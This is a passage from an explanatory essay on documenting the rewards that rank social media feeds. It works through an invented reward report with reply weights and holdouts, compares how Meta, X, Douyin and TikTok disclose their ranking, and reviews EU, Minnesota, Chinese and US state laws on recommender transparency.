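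| Known failure modes | On other feeds, authors started arguments to get replies | The same has happened here, mostly in political posts |
| Measurement details | Copies of the survey question and the reply button's design | Neither has changed |
| Affected but not measured | People whom posts mock; users' families | Unchanged |
| Holdout | 5% of users with a reply weight of 3 | 5% of users with a reply weight of 10 |
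| Update trigger | Satisfied answers more than 2.1 points below January, two months running | Unchanged |
| Who can act | The head of ranking sets the weight; the survey team can force a review | Unchanged |
| Next report | July, or sooner if triggered | October, or sooner if triggered |

The changelog entry for version 1.1 might read:

> July 6, 2026. The team cut the reply weight from 10 to 3 after the share of satisfied answers stayed below the threshold in May and June. In June, holdout users with a weight of 3 were 3 points more satisfied than everyone else and replied 7% less. The team expects the share of satisfied answers to return to about 60% by October and replies to fall by about 7%. If satisfaction does not recover, the team will look for a cause other than the reply weight.

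The team chose a weight of 3 because it had tested that weight on the holdout. A weight of 5, at which posts A and B tie, might be better, but the team has no evidence about it. Once everyone else is also at 3, the old holdout no longer differs from them, so the team moves a random 5% of users back to 10 as a new holdout. Otherwise, if satisfaction rose in October, the team couldn't tell whether the new weight or a quieter month of news was the cause.

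The prediction for October may well be wrong, because the holdout users saw posts by authors who were writing for a feed with a reply weight of 10, and these authors may now write differently. If replies fall by 15% instead of 7%, the gap will be a clue that authors have responded to the new weight. The team will be able to see that gap only because it wrote the prediction down.

Version 1.0 remains part of the record. Without it, the team would know that high predicted replies now go with only slightly more satisfaction, but not that the gap was 20 points when somebody chose the weight. The report also names people the survey doesn't reach. Naming them doesn't measure any harm to them, but it lets readers see the omission.

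### Adoption so far

There is no public sign that any company has adopted reward reports for a feed, though some may keep similar records internally. But the project was one of eight in a 2023 group of auditing tools that each received $50,000 from the Mozilla Technology Fund (Jayasuriya, 2024, *What's Ahead*). In *Reward Reports*, an undated Mozilla Foundation profile, Gilbert describes a system in which users report odd behaviour and their feedback goes into regular updates. He also mentions building partnerships with industry. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* introduces students to reward reports.

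Gilbert and colleagues planned to build a public collection of reports with contributions from the community. In January 2026, the project's website, Reward Reports, was still advertising for interns, and a biography on its team page described the summer of 2021 as upcoming. This is discouraging for a project about living documents. The idea may still be good, but somebody has to pay for the work of keeping a document up to date.

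No published study seems to have tested whether teams with reward reports notice problems sooner or fix more of them. A company with dozens of ranking teams could find out by asking a random half of them to keep reports for a year.

### Who acts on what the report contains?

Facebook's history suggests that a lack of documentation is often not the problem. Staff warned in memos about the side effects of the 2018 reward, but Zuckerberg would not extend a fix if doing so materially lowered that reward. A reward report would have put the warnings in one place, but it wouldn't have given the staff who wrote them any more power.

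Mehta and colleagues describe a precedent in American environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 introduced impact statements for major projects, and these often became justifications for the projects. But agencies also had to respond to every public comment, which opened up decisions they had previously made in private. The duty to respond may have achieved more than the statements did. Responding also takes a lot of work. One project in 2020 received about 59,000 comments.

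The reward report template has fields for recourse and update triggers, but filling them in doesn't by itself give anyone the power to act. In the invented report, the most important row may be the one on the survey team's power to force a review. If the company rewards the head of ranking for increasing replies, that person has little reason to cut the reply weight voluntarily. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues wanted outside auditors to be able to check the reports and courts to hear challenges based on them, which would require law as well as a template.

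### Can a report cover hundreds of terms?

The invented value model has two terms, but real ones can have hundreds. No team will write a careful paragraph on each, and few people would read them all. A team can instead export the full list of weights automatically with every version and explain only the terms that matter most. To find these, it can re-rank a sample of feeds with each term removed in turn and count how many of the top ten posts change.

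An average over all feeds would miss some important terms. For example, a summary of Facebook's largest terms might have left out the "angry" reaction because its effect was concentrated on a few posts. The team should therefore repeat the test for sensitive topics and for the posts with the highest reach. If a neural network produces the score directly, the report should instead contain the values built into the network's training labels.

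Small changes can also add up to a large one. If a team launches 100 changes in a year and each raises replies by 0.1%, replies rise by about 10.5% in total, although no single entry in the changelog looks important. A useful report would therefore list the individual changes and give their total effect for the year, measured against a holdout.

Even then, a report is current only up to its last update. Mehta and colleagues, who include the original proposal's lead author, concede that reward reports fall short of tracking a system's performance over time. They suggest combining them with standard metrics that sort and summarize continuous feedback from users. For a feed, the monthly survey results could go straight into the report, so the team would only have to write the explanations.

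### Will the authors be candid?

A team that describes its own failures gives critics, and possibly lawyers, evidence to use against it. This creates a conflict within the proposal, because the more useful a report is in court, the more reason the team has to write it vaguely. Mehta and colleagues cite an example from China, where companies must explain their algorithms to the government. Two scholars at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace examined a partly public filing on the "hot search" list of Weibo, a Chinese social network, and concluded that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed what the filing contained.

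Outsiders have less reason to hide problems when they write a reward report, but they also know less about the system. The BlenderBot report includes frank doubts about the chatbot's user ratings, but some of its fields are blank because the outsiders who wrote it didn't have the information. A platform could divide the work, with the ranking team supplying the weights, dates and predictions, and the survey team writing about what went wrong. Specific numbers also make a bad result harder to explain away. The feed's team could describe almost any result as progress towards healthier conversations, but its prediction of 60% satisfied answers will be wrong if the figure is still 57% in October.

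## What do platforms disclose about their rewards, and what does the law require?

No major platform is known to publish a reward report for its feed, but several publish other accounts of how they rank posts. An outsider judging a platform's proxy could check these accounts for the goal, the signals, the weights, the oversight metrics, the version and its date, the reason for each change, and the events that would trigger a review.

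### Meta's system cards

In June 2023, Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced 22 "system cards" in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram*. The cards are web pages that explain in plain language how Meta's AI systems choose content. Clegg wrote that no single prediction perfectly measures a post's value to someone, so Meta combines many, some based on behaviour and some on surveys. By April 2026, Meta's *Our approach to explaining ranking* listed 30 cards: 15 for Facebook, 10 for Instagram and Threads, and 5 for Horizon virtual-reality products.

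The card for the Facebook feed describes specific inputs but gives no weights. For example, to predict whether someone will scroll past a post, Meta uses how many seconds they spent on status updates in the past 14 days and how many times they quickly scrolled past the same friend's posts in the past week. The ten predictions at the top include whether a user will look at the list of people who liked a post but not whether they will comment on it, although comments were among the actions that counted most in Facebook's 2018 reward. In 2023 Meta also published how often it tended to use its signals, but a signal can be used in every score and hardly affect any of them.

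In its system card, Meta says the system predicts what people will find valuable and relevant, and later says it selects the content they are most likely to engage with. Meta gives no evidence in the card that people find the content they engage with valuable and relevant, which is the evidence someone would most want when checking whether engagement is a good proxy.

Each card has the date of its latest update but no list of changes. Meta last updated the feed card on June 24, 2026, and the *Facebook Video AI system* card on March 7, 2025. Readers can't tell from a new date whether Meta changed the ranking or just reworded the page.

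### X's code

Meta's cards still lack numerical weights, but Twitter published its own in 2023, including penalties. helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm* gives the weight of a predicted report as roughly -369, or 738 times the size of the weight for a like. Twitter explained in an accompanying note that it had first set the weights so that each kind of engagement contributed about equally to the average score, then adjusted them periodically to improve "platform metrics", which it didn't name.

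The 2023 code also contained labels for tracking posts by Elon Musk, Democrats and Republicans. Twitter's engineers said these were only for monitoring, but the company deleted them within hours of publishing the code. A commenter on mxstbr's *Source code for the X recommendation algorithm* pointed out that the repository then went more than two years between updates. For much of that time, the public code can't have been a reliable guide to the live feed.

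On January 10, 2026, Musk promised to publish, within seven days, all the code that selects posts and advertisements, and to repeat this every four weeks with notes on what had changed. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), X released the code on January 20. A four-week schedule would have produced five releases by mid-May, but a copy of the repository made after the May 15 release shows only three sets of changes in total.

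The May notes list seven updates, including a module for placing advertisements and a service that classifies posts. They cover what X added to the published code, but not what it changed in the live ranking or why. The formula in the accompanying description uses symbols instead of numbers for the weights, though the August version included the numbers. X also published a small trained model that lets people run the whole process on their own computers. They can't reproduce their own feeds, because it isn't the full model X uses.

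The newer code is easier to read but in some ways less informative. In 2023 the ranking used hundreds of hand-engineered features, which outsiders could inspect one by one. Now a transformer learns from each user's history, and the code doesn't show what it has learned. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* questions whether publishing part of the code brings clarity, because the role of X's Grok model in the ranking is unclear.

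X gave its fullest explanation of a change outside the repository, in Nikita Bier's statements about the bonus for replies to mutuals. Bier gave one reason in July and a different one in August. A dated changelog entry from July would have shown which reason the company had at the time.

### Douyin and TikTok

Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, launched a website about its recommendation algorithm on March 30, 2025, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025). The site describes the ranking score as the predicted probability of an action multiplied by the action's value. Pandaily's *Douyin's Algorithm Transparency Drive* (2025) lists the actions Douyin mentions, including likes, comments, returning to a saved video, and searching for related content later.

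Douyin explains why it began to combine several objectives in its ranking. When most of its videos were 15-second clips, it ranked them mainly by how likely people were to finish them, but longer videos did badly by that measure. This is the same duration bias that Kuaishou later corrected in its watch-time reward.

Cognitive Technology Team's *Understanding Douyin's Recommendation Algorithm*, a summary of Douyin's own explanation, reports that the value of an action also reflects creators' earnings and the health of the "ecosystem". The stated aim is to benefit users, creators and the platform together. Without the weights given to these factors, readers can't tell whose interests come first when a video earns its creator money but is bad for the viewer.

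Douyin has since added an interactive demonstration. Visitors can move a slider to make the recommendations more random and watch the system calculate scores for an imaginary user (Huanqiu, 2026). The demonstration is a good way to learn how a value model works, but it doesn't reveal the values Douyin uses. Platforms seldom give the reason for a ranking change in advance, but Douyin announced in January 2026 that it would adjust its algorithm to combat "anger baits", according to GMT8 Press' *Douyin* (2026).

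TikTok has published less about its formula. Tubefilter (2020) quotes the company as saying that finishing a longer video counts for more than being in the same country as its creator, but many different sets of weights would fit that description. A leaked internal document gave more detail. *What Makes TikTok Tick* presents the document's simplified formula, a weighted sum of predictions for likes, comments, playing time and plays, without numerical weights. According to Gizmodo, a TikTok spokesperson confirmed that the document was authentic.

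The table applies the seven tests. The last column follows the two published summaries of Douyin's explanation.

| | Meta's system cards | Twitter's code, 2023 | X's code, 2026 | Douyin's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Content people find valuable and relevant | Unnamed "platform metrics" | Content relevant to the user | Benefit to users, creators and the platform |
| Signals | Some, with detailed inputs | Yes | Yes | Many examples |
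| Weights | No | Yes | Missing in May, included in August | No |
| Oversight metrics | No | Labels for some authors, soon deleted | No | No |
| Version and date | Date of latest update only | Yes, but with a gap of over two years | Yes, but less often than promised | No version history |
| Reason for each change | No | Only in general terms | Not in the May notes | For one past change |
| Trigger for a review | No | No | No | No |

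X discloses the most about its formula, and Douyin gives the clearest reason for replacing a proxy. None of the four disclosures includes survey results or any other evidence that the reward still serves its stated goal.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

European law requires platforms to explain and examine their ranking. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act applies to all online platforms except those run by small companies. The other articles in this table apply only to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

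| Article | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| 27 | State the main parameters of its recommender system and the reasons for their relative importance |
| 34 | Assess systemic risks every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on them |
| 35 | Reduce those risks, for example by testing and adapting its recommender system |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year |
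| 38 | Offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling |
| 40 | Explain the system's design, logic and testing to regulators on request, and give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks |
| 42 | Publish the risk assessments and audit reports |

Article 27 doesn't require platforms to disclose numbers. Suppose the invented feed's terms explain that it considers likes and replies, and that replies count for more because they take more effort. That statement is true whether the reply weight is 10, which puts post B first, or 3, which puts post A first. The team could therefore switch between these weights and change which post ranks first without editing the terms.

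Article 34 comes closer to a reward report, because it names an event that triggers a review. It also covers effects that none of the four disclosures measures, including harm to minors, public debate, and physical and mental well-being. But the assessment is about risks to society, so a platform could complete it without finding out whether users value what they see. The auditors check whether the company has met its legal duties, not whether the proxy works. Companies can also remove confidential information from the reports they publish. Regulators can demand much more under Article 40, so the EU's rules probably reveal more to officials than to users.

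The European Commission has begun to use the act against engagement-driven design. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommender system breached the act. It said that TikTok's risk assessment had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. In effect, the Commission thought TikTok should have used these measures for oversight, though a team trying to increase time spent and return visits would count a rise in either as a success.

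### Minnesota's law on quality and preferences

A Minnesota law passed in 2024 comes closer to requiring platforms to disclose how the proxy relates to the goal. Minnesota Statutes' *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) requires a platform to explain how it assesses content quality and users' "expressed preferences", and how it weights those assessments against the other signals in its ranking.

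Minnesota Statutes' *Definitions* limits expressed preferences to considered, specific and unambiguous indications of what a user wants. It excludes time spent, comments and reshares, because people may comment on or share posts they think are bad. X therefore couldn't present longer reading times as evidence that it was following its users' preferences. The definition doesn't mention likes, so it's less clear whether they count.

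The law also requires platforms to describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, along with its effect on how much people view or engage with content that

- users call high or low quality;
- fits or conflicts with users' expressed preferences;
- breaks the platform's rules.

This may be the most useful disclosure rule in any of these laws for monitoring a proxy. With a few years of results, outsiders could check whether the changes that raised engagement also led people to see more of what they consider good. Netflix and Google make this comparison internally across many experiments. But the law doesn't explicitly require margins of error, and without them outsiders would struggle to separate real effects from noise.

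Platforms must also publish statistics on how unevenly people use them, including figures for the most active 0.1% of accounts, and on how many notifications they send between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. But the law doesn't require them to give quality any weight, so a platform that ranked purely by predicted replies could presumably comply by disclosing that it does so.

The law took effect in July 2025, but it has had little chance to work. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Snap, sued that month. It argues that choosing which posts to show is like editing a newspaper, so the First Amendment protects platforms from having to explain their choices. It also says the algorithms are trade secrets. MediaPost reports that the state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against NetChoice's members until the court rules on the group's request for an injunction. Under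 the agreed schedule, the last written arguments were due on January 23, 2026.

Meanwhile, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138*, an act from 2026, keeps all these duties and requires platforms to explain from July 2027 how they estimate users' ages. It also bans autoplay, infinite scrolling and feeds based on personal information on the accounts of children aged 15 or younger, though posts from accounts the child has chosen to follow are still allowed. A platform could therefore show these children a chronological feed, or probably one ranked by a quality score that is the same for everyone, but not one ranked by each child's predicted replies.

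### China's rules on recommendation algorithms

China has regulated recommendation algorithms since March 2022. The *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) require companies to publish the basic principles, purpose and main operating mechanisms of their algorithms. Companies must also review their models regularly, avoid models that induce addiction or excessive spending, and let users turn personalization off. Services that can influence public opinion must also file details with the government, including an assessment of their own algorithm.

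The duty to state a purpose goes further than the EU's Article 27, but companies can meet it without saying much. *点淘算法原理及信息处理情况说明* gives the purpose of the recommendation algorithm in Diantao, Alibaba's livestream shopping app, as showing users livestreams or videos. That describes what the system does rather than what it is for, and no evidence could show that the system had failed.

Chinese officials have gradually asked platforms to disclose more. In August 2022 they published a first list describing 30 algorithms, according to Zhang, in *Alibaba, ByteDance share 'prized algorithms' with Beijing for first time*. In August 2025 the internet regulator in Beijing ordered major platforms, including Douyin, to publish the rationale, objectives and mechanisms of their algorithms, as MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025) reports. Several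 platforms also began to overhaul their algorithms after a government campaign against "information bubbles", according to Dou (2025), in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down*.

The Chinese government also has its own goals for recommender systems. Article 1 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021) lists promoting "core socialist values" and protecting national security among the rules' aims, alongside protecting citizens' rights. A feed could satisfy the regulator and still serve its users badly, or serve them well without satisfying the regulator.

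### American cases on addictive design

American courts have ruled differently on laws that restrict what platforms may optimize. California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed", roughly one personalized with data about them, unless a parent consents. In August 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026) denied requests by TikTok, Meta and YouTube to block parts of the act. The ruling lets California enforce those parts while the companies' lawsuits continue, but doesn't settle whether the act is constitutional.

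In December 2025, by contrast, a federal court in Arkansas temporarily stopped the state from enforcing a different kind of law, Act 901 (*Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). The act makes platforms liable for certain harmful effects that a "design, algorithm, or feature" has on a user. NetChoice argued that it was too vague and violated the First Amendment.

A company can tell in advance whether a feed uses a child's viewing history, so it knows what California's law forbids. A law like Arkansas's is closer to what people care about but much harder to apply, because the company would have to predict how a feed will affect each person, and even the best field experiments can predict only average effects.

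States can also sue under existing laws. Minnesota's attorney general sued TikTok in August 2025 over design features that he says draw young people into excessive use. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office announced in March 2026 that the case could go ahead (*Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok*, 2026), though the state still has to prove its claims. Such cases can force companies to hand over internal documents. The detailed public record of Facebook's 2018 reward came from internal documents rather than the company's official explanations.

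### Long-term user value

Laws that disclose or forbid certain rewards leave open what a platform should optimize instead. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) proposes designing recommender systems around users' deliberative, forward-looking preferences, and sets out which kinds of evidence should count:

- settings and controls that users choose themselves, which it considers the most robust evidence;
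- the accounts users follow, where few people use controls;
- surveys, and predictions of survey answers for people who weren't asked;
- small groups of users who deliberate at length about how the system should work.

Under this proposal, a platform cannot rely on engagement alone. If it predicts long-term value from behaviour, it has to support the prediction with explicit statements from users or a representative sample of them. Outsiders could then test the result by surveying people about regret and loss of self-control. If many users regret their time on the platform, the design has failed, regardless of the company's own metrics.

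The survey of regret is the best part of the proposal, because the platform doesn't write the questions or train on the answers. The institute doesn't say how many regretful users would count as a failure, though, and a regulator would need a number. Its advice on followed accounts is less convincing. In the 2023 experiment on X, the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, so a list of followed accounts partly records what earlier rankings promoted.

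Two Minnesota bills would turn similar ideas into law. track.mn's *HF3980* summarizes a bill that would require platforms to run long-term holdouts, publish yearly disclosures and undergo independent audits. The Senate bill in track.mn's *SF4380* would require platforms to disclose their inputs and the relative importance of each, and to set defaults that favour long-term value. Holdouts would add a comparison of what happens to people with and without the ranking, which most existing disclosures lack.

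### Does disclosure do more harm than good?

Meta's main argument for withholding some signals is that people could use them to evade its defences. This is reasonable for the signals Clegg was writing about, which help identify harmful content. A spammer who knows exactly what triggers a filter can stay just below the threshold. X seems less worried about this, since its May release includes code for detecting spam.

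The argument for secrecy is weaker for the weights on likes and replies. Facebook didn't publish its 2018 weights, yet people running pages worked out that one-word comments were valuable, and political parties in several countries noticed that attacks spread further. *What Makes TikTok Tick* reports that TikTok's formula penalized videos in which creators asked for likes, so creators were already gaming it before the document leaked. They can do this without knowing the formula because they can see which of their posts do well.

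Publication may still make gaming quicker or more precise. helloai's guide to X's code is partly for people who are "trying to be seen on the platform", and other creators will have read it for the same reason. But such guides may not work, and no published study appears to compare what creators posted before and after a platform released its weights. The model by Immorlica and colleagues suggests that the effect on users could be good or bad. A platform could test this by publishing the weights for one type of content first and tracking survey answers about that content.

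The case for trade secrecy depends on what a platform would have to reveal. Meta, X, Douyin and TikTok have all described the general formula, which is some version of predicting what people will do and combining the predictions. The exact weights could be more valuable, because finding good ones takes large experiments. But X has published its weights twice. This doesn't prove that publication is harmless, but it makes it harder for other companies to argue that no platform could publish its weights without serious harm. A reward report would not need to include the trained models or user data, which would be much more useful to a competitor.

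The best-supported objection to publishing a formula is that it doesn't reveal the formula's effects. The code Twitter published in 2023 showed that it gave replies far more weight than likes. To find out what people thought of the resulting feeds, Milli and colleagues had to ask hundreds of users about individual posts. The published weights did help later researchers explain why a feed might promote posts that clash with users' values, but they were useful mainly in combination with data about people.

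This is a reason to disclose more. The complete formula for the invented feed, 1 × P(like) + 10 × P(reply), fits on one line, but publishing it would not show that users were satisfied with 70% of the posts with high predicted replies in January and only 61% in June. The formula was the same in both months.
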